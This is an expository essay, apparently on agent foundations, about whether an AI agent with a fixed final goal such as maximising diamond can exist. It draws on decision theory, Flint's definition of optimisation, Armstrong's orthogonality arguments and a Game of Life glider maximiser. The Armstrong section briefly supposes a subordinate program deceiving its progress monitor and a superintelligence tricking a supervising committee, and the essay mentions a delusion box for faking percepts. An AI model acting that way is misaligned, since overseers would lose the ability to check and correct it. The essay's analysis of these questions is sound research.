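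However, this formula doesn't give the agent stable preferences over histories. On Monday, both of Tuesday's options are still in the future, so they affect only the second part of the formula. The agent would prefer to be harsh on Tuesday, because 3 is more than 1, and would arrange this in advance if it could do so kindly. On Tuesday it would regret the arrangement. The agent that measures delays from today has the same problem. Grietzer expects such conflicts to be rare, because a practice survives only if acting well is normally also an effective way to make later actions good.

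Grietzer nevertheless thinks that agents of this kind would be more stable than ordinary optimisers. When a kind action spreads kindness, that success reinforces the habit of acting kindly. By contrast, a government that protects democracy with a secret police creates an organisation with its own interests, which may distort the government's aims. The same principle applies to the parts of a single agent, since each part can follow the practice's standard directly. The mechanism is plausible, but Grietzer offers no experiment that tests it. The practice's standards also develop, so the practice could remain stable while what the agent tries to bring about changes greatly.

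It is also unclear where a practice ends. Opening a program or looking up a paper seems to be part of mathematics, but Grietzer asks whether harvesting the Earth for computing power could be too. He suggests that separate practices would govern how resources are gathered, and that virtues such as honesty and kindness would limit all of them. A critic of virtue-based designs doubts that this could work, arguing that a virtue is a pattern of behaviour produced by some motive, not itself a motive. An agent can predict consequences and choose the plan that best meets a criterion, but the critic knows of no equally general method for turning intelligence into virtuous action.

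### Deliberating about ends

Philosophers questioned fixed ends long before the debate about artificial agents. Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) states the opposing view in its title. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Kolnai and Bernard Williams the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

*Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) illustrates what such reasoning might involve with the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and the company Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without changing or stopping. This goal was too indefinite for anyone to start building, or even for a supplier to bid to make a part. The designers first had to decide what they wanted.

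David Wiggins finds a similar idea in Aristotle. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980), he distinguishes two ways something can serve an end. It can be a means that causes the end, as a drug causes pain relief, or it can be a constituent of the end, so that having it already counts as achieving some or all of that end. A friendship might be part of a good life in this second way. Someone who asks what a good life consists of is trying to specify her end, and Wiggins says Aristotle regarded this as partly an intellectual problem.

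The argument against fixed ends is then:

1. People often start with ends that are too vague to act on.
2. They can specify these ends well or badly, depending on how the result fits their other ends.
3. A vague end doesn't determine its own best specification, so specifying it isn't just a search for the means to achieve it.
4. Rational deliberation can therefore determine ends as well as means.

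Henry Richardson develops the second premise in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, where he uses Aristotle's account of practical wisdom to explain how people can avoid specifying their ends arbitrarily. Elijah Millgram's *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* adds that we may find that the things we desire are incompatible when we learn what they are really like, and that if we do, reason requires us to revise our desires.

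Followers of David Hume reply that reason can only find the means to ends that people already have. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, anticipates the objection that his side has won a "purely verbal victory", since people might modify their ends by deliberating without doing so rationally. Humeans can also concede that an agent can rationally give up one end for the sake of the others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants professional success more than leisure decides to take less leisure. Her overall priorities needn't have changed. If they already rank every combination of leisure and success, she has only worked out what that ranking implies.

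This reply works if the complete ranking already exists. Before the Aramis designers had considered how many passengers a cabin should hold, they may have had no preference between a cabin for four and one for ten, and there may have been no hidden fact about their desires that would settle the matter. In that case, deliberation creates part of the ranking instead of discovering it.

An agent can make its end more specific without changing its goal, provided it keeps the preferences it already had. If the designers choose the cabin for four and keep everything they had already decided, they extend their goal by filling a gap in it. But if they find that direct journeys cost too much and allow a change of cabins on the way, they replace their goal with a different one, because they have given up part of what they wanted.

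We can't always tell whether an agent has specified an end or revised it. Richardson argues that ends needn't apply without exception to every possible action. If "no changes" only meant "no changes on normal journeys", allowing a change at a remote station is consistent with the original end. We can therefore make almost any revision look like a specification by supposing that the original end had unstated exceptions. To call a goal fixed, we need to know what it excluded before the agent encountered the difficult case.

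Under the strict definition of a fixed goal, an agent changes its goal even when it fills a gap in its preferences, because it previously had no utility function that ranked those options. We could relax the definition to require only that the agent never reverse a preference. Many people's long-term projects might then qualify, at least for a time. But two agents with the same vague goal could fill its gaps differently and later work against each other, as the two diamond-makers did over carbon-14.

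Some philosophers would say that the ultimate end stays the same while people's ideas about it improve. Everyone might want to live well, but disagree or change their minds about what living well involves. Wiggins reports Aristotle's view that we wish for something because we think it good, rather than the other way round. If there are facts about what is good, a person could keep this end for life and learn more about it. But she can't use "live well" to guide her choices until she has some account of what it means, and her choices will change whenever that account does.

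Richardson considers the objection that an ultimate end is a philosopher's invention that has no place in ordinary deliberation. If this objection is right, it would count against his account of how people revise their ultimate end, but it would not support the idea that they have a fixed one.

Ordinary means–end rationality also doesn't require an agent to keep its ends. Suppose a designer wants direct journeys and learns that they require a new kind of motor. On a widely discussed view described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rationality requires him either to pursue the motor or to stop wanting direct journeys. The argument that a rational agent will protect its goal depends on the further premise that the agent uses its present goal to judge whether to give that goal up.

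### Goals as models of a desired world

An alternative to the utility function should explain how goals guide action without requiring the agent to rank every possible history of the world. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo suggests that a goal is like a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea "inchoate" because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. He suspects that a world-model consists of many smaller models that sometimes contradict each other, and that the important question is how they reach a consensus.

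Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, and goal-models as local but deep. A typical utility function can score almost any possible world, but it uses simple features, such as how much each person consumes. An architect's goal-model of a great cathedral is much richer, and includes how all the parts fit together. But she may be unable to give an unfinished cathedral a meaningful score, or to choose between a 30 per cent chance of one design and a 60 per cent chance of another. She makes whatever change seems to bring the building closer to her ideal.

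This resembles what Demski calls control, as opposed to selection. A rocket aimed at a target keeps checking and correcting its course, without comparing the costs of missing in different directions. Control works best when an agent is already close to its goal. Ngo contrasts a chief executive, who tries to keep a company growing steadily, with a schoolchild who wants to run a company one day. The child first has to select a plan by considering how likely each one is to succeed.

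An agent needs criteria to choose a plan, and Ngo thinks these may come from another control process. People have identities, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", and choose goals and plans that fit them. Asked by a commenter where identities come from, he replied that new ones fit earlier ones, and that the process started with whatever the brain found rewarding. An identity can still become strong enough to survive torture.

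Existing programs show that an agent can act towards a goal without calculating utilities. One commenter on *On Goal-Models* describes decision transformers, programs that learn to predict the actions in recordings, such as those of people playing a video game. To make such a program play well, we have it predict what a player would do in a game that ends in victory, then carry out that prediction. It performs reasonably well, but doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to win. Suppose that of 100 recorded players, 90 went left and 45 of them won, while 10 went right and 9 of them won. A program that imitates the 54 winners will go left about 83 per cent of the time, even though a player who goes right is much more likely to win.

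An agent with a goal-model could thus have a constant goal and still be a poor optimiser. To move the world reliably towards its ideal, it would need a way to compare distant and uncertain plans, including the gambles that the architect can't rank. The comparisons must cover the options the agent actually meets, though not every possible history. The closer they come to satisfying the usual axioms, the more they resemble a utility function over those options.

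Its corrections would also have to respond to the world itself. Ngo observes that people protect their identities partly by ignoring evidence that contradicts those identities. Someone who wants to be generous can preserve her self-image by giving more away or by no longer noticing the people she refuses to help. In the second case, much as with the delusion box, control keeps her self-image stable without making her more generous.

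The ideal would also have to survive changes in the agent's world-model. A commenter thinks goal-models have an advantage here, because they can contain reasons why the parts of a goal belong together. For example, if an architect discovers that her chosen stone will crumble, she can use her understanding of what the stone was for to find a replacement. But nobody has given a general rule for repairing goals in this way, or shown that a long series of repairs would preserve the original ideal.

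Stability would depend on whatever determines the agent's goals. A person could keep the identity "I'm successful" all her life while moving from music to law to politics. For an agent like her to optimise the world for one set of preferences, its identity would have to keep selecting the same ideal, or contain that ideal. Some goals don't describe an ideal that an agent could approach and then maintain. An agent could steer towards a full vault and stop when it was full, but "as much diamond as possible" gives it no particular state to aim for until it has worked out how much diamond is possible.

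## What would an argument that such an agent exists have to show?

Even if people and firms don't have fixed final goals, a single example of an agent that does would show that such agents are possible. An example has to specify the agent's world, its preferences and what counts as success, which is easy if the world is small enough.

### A world with two states

Suppose a vault is either full of diamond or empty. At each step an agent sees which it is and chooses an action. Guarding a full vault keeps it full with probability 0.9, while leaving it alone keeps it full with probability 0.5. Refilling an empty vault works with probability 0.5, and waiting never fills it. The agent gets a utility of 1 at every step when the vault is full and 0 when it is empty, and discounts future utility by a factor γ of 0.9 per step. It knows all these numbers.

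A world like this, with finitely many states and actions and known probabilities, is a finite Markov decision process. A standard theorem says that in any such world, whatever the utilities of the states, some policy is optimal from every starting state, and its choices depend only on the current state. The proof goes as follows:

1. Guess how much utility the agent can get from each state s onwards, and call the guess V(s).
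2. Improve the guess with the formula V′(s) = u(s) + γ × max(a) Σ(s′) P(s′, given s and a) × V(s′). This adds the utility of the current state to the discounted value of the best action.
3. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the improved guesses differ by at most γd. Taking averages and picking the best action can't enlarge the difference, and γ shrinks it.
4. Repeated improvement therefore leads from any guess to the same values, V*, which the formula leaves unchanged.
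5. If the first guess is zero everywhere, the nth guess is the best total over n steps. Everything after that adds less and less as n grows, so no policy can do better than V*.
6. In each state, pick an action that gives the maximum in the formula. An agent that always does this gets exactly V*, so its policy is optimal.

V* is about 8.59 when the vault is full and 7.03 when it is empty. Leaving a full vault alone for one step would lower the value from 8.59 to 8.03, and waiting beside an empty one would lower it from 7.03 to 6.33. The agent should therefore guard a full vault and refill an empty one. These choices don't depend on the date, so the agent will make the same ones if it repeats the calculation after a thousand steps. If we give the empty vault a utility of 1 and the full vault 0, the same method produces an agent that keeps the vault empty.

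A program that carries out the calculation chooses by its beliefs and utilities, although the optimal policy is only a table with two rows, and a machine that just followed the table would be much like a thermostat. The program's preferences are about the vault because its designers assigned utilities to the vault's states and let it observe those states. These preferences never change, and in this world the agent never has to learn anything or build a successor.

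The theorem gives weaker support for the last requirement, that the agent's actions move the world towards what it prefers. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better. If refilling worked only once in a million attempts, an optimal policy would still exist, but the vault would nearly always be empty.

### Removing the assumptions

Full observation is the easiest assumption to remove. Suppose the agent sees the vault only through a camera that is right 80 per cent of the time. If it thinks the vault is equally likely to be full or empty, and the camera shows a full vault, its probability that the vault is full rises to 80 per cent. These probabilities summarise everything in the agent's past that bears on the future, so we can treat each set of them as a state and repeat the proof, which still works with infinitely many states. The agent's utility still depends on the vault, so it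 gains nothing by putting a photograph in front of the camera, provided its model allows for photographs. A broken camera would make the agent less successful, but some policy would still be optimal.

The agent might also not know how its world works. If it is considering finitely many sets of rules, we can treat the true set as a hidden part of the state, and the same proof applies. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 result for generalised AIXI covers infinitely many possible environments, though it uses utilities that depend on actions and percepts. But these policies are optimal by the agent's own beliefs, and an agent with unlucky beliefs may never try the better furnace. Guaranteeing success in the actual world would require another premise, such as that the agent can recover from any mistake it makes while learning.

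All these proofs assume that somebody has assigned a utility to every state of every world the agent considers. If the agent adopts an ontology its designers never thought of, u(s) is undefined for the new states, so an existence proof would need a rule for assigning their utilities. Tětek and colleagues' result implies that an exact maximiser's loss would be small if the rule's utilities were always close to the correct ones. But it is hard to say what makes a utility correct. De Blanc's translation method doesn't settle this, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only to concepts that meet its conditions. Kosoy and Appel's rule is more general, but it implies that the agent can never prefer the universe to run fewer computations.

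Placing the agent inside its world changes the formula itself. The state now includes the agent's computer, so it already determines what the agent will do, or how likely each action is. The maximum disappears, leaving

V(s) = u(s) + γ Σ(s′) P(s′, given s) × V(s′)

This formula predicts how well things will go but leaves nothing to choose, though we can still ask how a designer should arrange the matter in some region at the start. If there are finitely many possible arrangements, at least one has the highest expected utility. This proves that a best arrangement exists for any utility function, but that arrangement might be a rock rather than an agent. A useful proof would have to show that some arrangement does well, and that it does so by modelling the world and comparing actions. To account for the comparison, the proof would need the theory of counterfactuals that Demski and Garrabrant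 say is missing.

Limits on computation matter even in simple worlds. With γ at 0.9, the method in the proof needs 66 rounds of improvement to reduce an error of 10 to below 0.01. That is quick for two states, but a world with a hundred on-off features has 2^100 states, or about 10^30, and each round has to go through all of them. Programs can avoid this in particular worlds by exploiting regularities. A general existence proof would have to identify a class of worlds, rich enough to be interesting, in which a program with limited time gets close to the best possible result. If the agent is embedded, the proof would also have to count the energy and matter the computer uses.

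Everitt and colleagues' theorem shows that an exactly optimal agent that can modify itself will keep its goal if it correctly predicts its own behaviour. A limited agent makes small mistakes, so a proof would have to show that these don't accumulate. It would also have to explain how the agent can trust a successor despite the Löbian obstacle.

The argument would have to remove all of the assumptions at once, because an agent in the real world has to do without all of them. Removing each one separately isn't enough, since a method that overcomes one difficulty may depend on an assumption that another difficulty rules out. Everitt and colleagues' theorem allows self-modification but gives the agent unlimited computation. With reflective oracles, agents like AIXI can be placed in worlds that contain other such agents, but those agents maximise rewards in their percepts.

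### A small target from many starting points

An existence argument needs a separate definition of success, because being optimal is not the same as being successful. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* offers one that doesn't require dividing the world into an agent and its environment. Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. The system must still do this when something disturbs it.

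One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate partway through, the program still arrives at the same answer. Another is a team of people building a house. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Balls rolling on a billiard table are not an optimising system, because if somebody moves one of them, they will come to rest in a different arrangement. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not one either, because a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return.

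An optimising system needn't contain an agent. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley meets the definition, and so does a tree that grows to its full height after losing a branch. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system overcome more obstacles, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. But it also makes the system fragile in a new way, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the top instead. Flint calls the ease of giving a system a different target its retargetability.

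The agent with the vault meets a probabilistic version of this definition. Under the optimal policy, the vault is full about 83.3 per cent of the time in the long run. Whether the vault starts full or empty, the probability that it is full after ten steps is within 0.01 percentage points of that figure. The same is true ten steps after a thief empties it. If nobody guards or refills it, a full vault has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of still being full after ten steps. Our guarantee covers a single theft, but not a thief who returns at every step.

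A guarantee of success therefore has this general form: for every starting point in C and every disturbance in D, the system will reach the target set P by time T with probability at least 1 − δ. Without such a guarantee, the claim that an agent optimises the world for its preferences is too easy to satisfy. *Defining optimization* points out that we could describe any course of events as optimising for exactly the outcome it produced. Even a clockwork toy can hit its target if C contains only one starting point, and so can a rock if P contains nearly everything.

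Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives a similar definition for a simple artificial world. A pattern is robust for a target within a set of surroundings if it reaches the target in all of those surroundings. They distinguish reaching a target once from reaching it and staying there, and an agent with a fixed goal would usually have to stay there. They leave open how to measure the size of a target set or a set of surroundings, for example by counting configurations or by the length of the shortest description.

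The diamond maximiser doesn't quite fit the definition, because it always prefers more diamond. Flint notices the same problem with a person who wants money, since no bank balance is the final target. One solution is to let P contain, for example, every history with at least 90 per cent of the diamond that the best possible machine would have made. A lower percentage gives the weaker version of the fifth demand. Every closed system eventually runs down, so the guarantee also needs either a time limit or an assumed outside source of power, as Flint suggests.

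Even a strong guarantee of this kind wouldn't by itself show that the system chooses by its beliefs and utilities. It might show this if C included enough different worlds, since a machine that doesn't know which world it is in would seem to need some way of finding out. Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists the problem of proving that a process that optimises successfully in a wide range of worlds must model its world and choose its actions accordingly. It also lists the search for a satisfactory formal definition of optimisation.

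### Armstrong's super-agent

Existing arguments for agents with arbitrary goals don't provide such a guarantee. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. His main argument has five steps:

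1. We can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so that the agent gets a reward for achieving what the goal requires.
2. AIXI is the best possible maximiser of reward signals.
3. In theory, therefore, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal.
4. Imagine giving an agent like AIXI the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve the first agent's goal.
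5. It would use its vast intelligence to design the most effective such AI, so an effective AI with that goal can exist in our world.

The first step assumes that something can measure how much diamond there is, no matter how the agent's percepts and ontology change. Armstrong says in a footnote that this raises subtle issues, which he sets aside. His argument therefore assumes that the second demand on an agent with a fixed goal is met. A real reward signal would also give the agent a reason to use Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

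The fifth step has the same weakness as the proof that a best arrangement of matter exists. The super-agent would find the most effective design that physics allows, but that design would be poor if every design is poor. We can conclude that the design is effective only if we assume that an effective one exists.

Armstrong also gives a more persuasive version of the argument, which starts from the denial of his claim. Anyone who denies it must hold that there is some goal for which no efficient real-world program can exist. Then a society would fail to build one even if it spent a million years and huge resources trying. A rich society that badly wanted to achieve the goal would also fail, because Armstrong counts the society itself as a program. He finds this second implication contrary to everything we know about people. His argument makes it implausible that planning for paperclips is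 much harder than planning for anything else. But societies reinterpret their goals, and his informal definition of having a goal requires only that an agent achieve similar outcomes from very different starting positions. That is close to Flint's definition, which a ball in a valley satisfies.

He also describes ways to build an agent with a chosen goal out of parts that don't share it. For example, a simple program could measure progress towards the goal and threaten to erase a much more intelligent program if there was too little. Or a human-level AI with the goal could ask an "oracle" (a superintelligent AI that answers questions accurately) what each action would lead to, then choose the best action. The combination would be superintelligent and have the human-level AI's goal.

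In these designs, intelligence doesn't have to come with a particular goal. But the simple program has to recognise diamond as well as count it, and the human-level AI has to understand the oracle's answers about a world it may not have concepts for. If the threatened program is clever enough to deceive the one that measures its progress, the whole system no longer has the goal its designers chose. Armstrong similarly concedes that a design in which a committee supervises a superintelligence would fail if the superintelligence could always trick the committee.

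In another of his designs, no agent keeps the goal for more than a day. We offer an AI a later reward for working towards the goal for a day, turn it off in the evening without giving the reward, and start a fresh copy in the morning. The series of copies might pursue the same goal for centuries, although no copy has it as a final goal. The stability would have to come from whatever restarts the copies and gives them their instructions.

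Armstrong says that his results don't prove his claim for agents people could build. For those, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals. He also discusses which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, rather than how goals change over time. He expects goals to survive self-improvement because designers, or the agent itself, would try to preserve them. This repeats the argument for goal preservation, which depends on their ability to do so.

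### From a tractable goal to an agent

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis on Arbital is based on how hard the goal is to achieve. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip they made, people could work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and search for a policy that produces many, so the goal is tractable. Under the weak thesis, it follows that some possible agent optimises for paperclips because it wants them. Under the strong thesis, this agent also needn't be complicated, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and it would be as good at making paperclips as people would be if the aliens paid them enough.

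The thesis doesn't cover every goal. Nobody could work out how to make a scrambled numerical summary of the universe's quantum state equal zero, so the thesis doesn't predict an agent good at this. Goals that specify the agent's own reasoning, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips, are also exceptions.

The comparison with payment leaves out two of the demands. The aliens who pay for paperclips also decide what counts as one. If someone invents a new material, people can ask the aliens whether paperclips made from it count, or make some and see whether the money arrives. People also don't need to keep wanting paperclips, because they want the money. An agent that values paperclips for their own sake has to recognise them in every new ontology without the aliens' help, and make sure its successors value them too.

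Arbital addresses the second of these problems explicitly. The tractability of a goal includes only the problem of finding actions that achieve it in the outside world. If it were especially hard for an agent to keep pursuing paperclips, or to design a successor that would, this would count against the thesis. That makes the thesis a substantive claim, but its defenders also have to prove stability, and they can't infer it from the fact that people know how to make paperclips.

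One of their other arguments is that the space of possible minds is enormous. A million bits can describe 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. But as Arbital acknowledges, the same argument would support the existence of a highly capable mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. The number of possible minds isn't enough to establish that one of them has a given property. For example, none of these minds can store two million random bits.

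Formulas for agents with unlimited computation are better evidence, because their designers can insert any utility function. Most of the simple formulas leave out self-modification, so they don't rule out that reflection would interfere with some goals. Arbital reports that by early 2017 there were also reflective agents with stable preferences. Their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n took 2^(2^n) steps, a size of 5 would take about four billion steps and a size of 10 about 10^308. Nothing in this work suggested that faster versions would exist only for some goals, but it didn't prove that they exist for every goal.

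In the discussion below the article, Christiano accepted that the thesis was very likely if the agent only had to be half as efficient as its rivals. But he thought 99 per cent confidence was far too high if the thesis meant that an agent with any goal could approach the efficiency of the best possible agent. Arbital also reports his suggestion that perhaps only some tractable utility functions are stable in powerful agents with limited computation. These might be functions of what the agent senses, because training can check those directly. In that case, a capable agent could have a fixed goal about what it senses but not about diamond.

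The arguments rely on the five demands in different ways:

| Argument | Chooses by beliefs and utilities | Preferences concern the world | Preferences stay constant | Preferences survive learning and succession | Moves the world towards them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-world proof | True of a program that does the calculation | Assumed | Assumed | Never put to the test | Proved only by comparison with other policies |
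| Armstrong | Assumed | Assumed, because the goal is measurable | Assumed | Inferred from what designers and agents would want | Inferred from what a super-agent could design |
| Weak orthogonality thesis | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Needs a separate argument | Inferred from tractability |
| Strong orthogonality thesis | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Claimed to add no difficulty | Inferred from tractability |

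### The glider maximiser

Another way to show that an agent exists is to construct one in a world whose physics we know completely. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an unlimited grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on only if exactly three are. Some patterns of cells move, such as the glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. People have also built working computers out of patterns of cells.

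Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* describes an agent that lives in this world and wants gliders. Its utility is the number of gliders at each time t in the region the agent could affect, multiplied by β^t and added up over all times, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9, one glider that lasts for ever from the start is worth 10. Two gliders that appear at step 10 and last for ever are worth 2 × 0.9^10 × 10, or about 7. The total has an upper limit because the region grows only with the square of time, while β^t shrinks exponentially.

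Unlike the diamond maximiser's designers, Kosoy doesn't have to work out what the goal refers to, because a glider is an exact pattern in the world's basic physics. She then removes the assumption that the agent knows it lives in the Game of Life. She represents every possible universe as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and chooses a code that turns any such sequence into a history of the grid. The utility function rewards gliders among cells that obey the Game of Life's rules and penalises cells that don't. In our universe, the agent would care about gliders in a Game of Life running on somebody's laptop, because a short program could extract the states of the game's cells from a description of the universe.

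The choice of code is partly arbitrary. Changing it can multiply a universe's weight by up to about 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates between the codes. For a 20-bit program, that is about a million. A commenter objected that evidence can correct an arbitrary choice of probabilities but not an arbitrary choice of utilities. Kosoy replied that the choice is no more arbitrary than the choice of programming language for weights like AIXI's. This arbitrariness may be acceptable if we only want to show that some fixed goal is possible, since each code gives a definite utility function, but it is less satisfactory if designers have a particular goal in mind.

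Kosoy also proposes a condition on utility functions that would prevent the procrastination paradox. In her version of the paradox, the agent gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. Histories in which it presses later and later approach the one in which it never presses, yet the utility drops from 1 to 0 at the limit. Kosoy rules out such drops by requiring utility functions to be upper semicontinuous. This means that when a sequence of histories approaches a limit, the utility of the limit must be at least as high as the value their utilities approach.

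This condition is weaker than the continuity Wyeth and Hutter require. It allows a utility function that gives 1 if a vault is never empty and 0 otherwise, because it lets utility jump upwards at the limit. If there are finitely many actions and percepts at each step, the condition still guarantees that a Cartesian agent has an optimal policy, for the same reason that an upper semicontinuous function on a compact set has a maximum.

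Kosoy specifies the agent's preferences but doesn't give a pattern of cells that has them. To apply the proposed decision rule, the agent must work out what the expected utility would be if its own program output a given action. This requires probabilities for the behaviour of its own program and a way to avoid the five-and-ten problem. Kosoy also doesn't calculate how many gliders such an agent would make.

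Flint's *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* shows how much a successful construction would have to achieve. Flint asks whether we could arrange the cells in one corner of a huge grid so that, after enough steps, the whole grid looks roughly like a smiley face. The corner covers much less than a trillionth of the grid's area, and the other cells start at random, without our seeing them first. If such an arrangement exists, a small pattern can control a large world. Flint thinks building an AI out of cells is a plausible way to do this, but leaves the question open.

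Existing machines in the Game of Life are very fragile. Changing almost any cell in a computer built there will stop it working. A machine that moves has to rebuild itself in a new place, and it would have to do this while sensing its surroundings and surviving collisions. The problem is worse for a glider maximiser, because the gliders it makes could damage it. Enthusiasts have tried to find one part of such a machine, a pattern that clears away the debris that random cells leave behind.

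Krakovna and Kumar suggest that it may also be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. We can make a computer built of cells pursue many different targets by changing its input, but a stray glider can change its input too. The orthogonality thesis leads people to imagine a goal as a small, replaceable part of an intelligent machine. Such a machine would need special protection to keep its goal. It could store several copies, as a tree stores its DNA in every cell. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage, two or more of three copies will be damaged only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But a glider could also hit the part that compares the copies.

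### What would prove it impossible?

One example would prove that such an agent exists, so an impossibility proof has to rule out every design, and the failure of a particular design proves little. AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can only have preferences about its sensory data, but Arbital notes that other designs may not have this limit. The Löbian obstacle likewise applies to agents that require a certain kind of proof. A general impossibility result would have to show that every reliable way of trusting a successor meets a similar obstacle.

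Complete control of the grid is provably impossible, for several reasons given in Flint's appendix to the Game of Life question. Some configurations can never arise from an earlier state. If the corner we control has k cells, it has only 2^k starting arrangements, too few to produce every possible final state of the whole grid. The random part of the grid might also be empty except for a copy of our pattern, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner. The grid would then always be symmetrical under that rotation and could never show an ordinary smiley face. Flint therefore asks only for something close to a simple target. He suggests requiring success for 99 per cent of random starting states, or even just 1 per cent, because some starting states contain rival patterns.

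These results show that no agent can succeed in every environment, but one might still succeed in most of them. They also leave open whether an agent could have the goal. Armstrong thinks an agent could even want to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realise it had to show that classical logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have sometimes tried to do. If classical logic is consistent, the agent would certainly fail, but it could still keep the goal.

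In a 2026 discussion of the orthogonality thesis, one participant argued that contradictions do rule out stable goals in some cases. The participant was considering a single agent that controls the world and never changes its goal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent may want to build something that meets several requirements.
2. The requirements may contradict each other in a way that nobody notices at first, perhaps because some of them refer to the agent itself.
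3. When the agent discovers the contradiction, it can't go on pursuing all of them.
4. So an agent with a stable goal isn't possible for every goal.

The participant thought narrow or local goals were different. Engineers could write such a goal in a programming language that checks programs against exact specifications, then build it permanently into a chip. The remaining obstacles would be time, money and power.

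Suppose an agent wants a catalogue that lists every catalogue that doesn't list itself, and no others. It can decide correctly whether to list each of the other catalogues. But listing its own catalogue would break the rule, and so would leaving it out. No catalogue can meet the requirement, and the agent may not notice this until the work is nearly complete.

What happens next depends on how the agent represents its goal. If its utility is 1 for a perfect catalogue and 0 for anything else, every possible history has a utility of 0. The function stays the same, but it no longer gives the agent a reason to choose one action over another. If its utility is the number of correct entries minus the number of errors, the agent will accept one unavoidable error. In both cases, the description used to define the utility function is contradictory, but the function itself isn't, because it assigns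 exactly one number to each history.

The third step therefore shows that the agent can't succeed, but not that it must change its goal. Proving that such an agent can't exist would take a further premise, such as that a rational agent always replaces a requirement it knows it can't meet. That premise is plausible for people who specify their ends as they go along, but an agent with a complete utility function has nothing left to specify.

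The participant attributed the difficulty to "Goedelian considerations". Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An agent may therefore be unable to prove that a complicated set of requirements is free of contradictions, but the requirements can still be consistent. Armstrong gives a clearer case of a goal that conflicts with increasing intelligence. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the cleverer being it could become. The cleverer being could not prove that statement, so the goal moves out of reach as the agent improves. Goals like this refute the claim that every goal is compatible with every level of intelligence. They don't affect the diamond maximiser, because its goal doesn't involve the agent's own abilities.

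The permanent chip doesn't prove that such an agent is possible either. A chip that always keeps one vault full could have a fixed goal, as a chess program does. But if the chip also had to learn new physics and build successors, the designers' exact specification would have to define what counts as diamond in the new theories, and the chip would have to pass it on.

The difficulty of an impossibility proof also depends on what the agent has to guarantee. If it only has to leave the world with a little more diamond than otherwise, a press that turns graphite into diamond for a year makes enough, although it isn't an agent. If the agent has to keep its vault full for ever in a closed world, the second law of thermodynamics already rules it out. A proof against the diamond maximiser would have to apply to an agent between these extremes, one that makes nearly as much diamond as physics allows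 in the time available.
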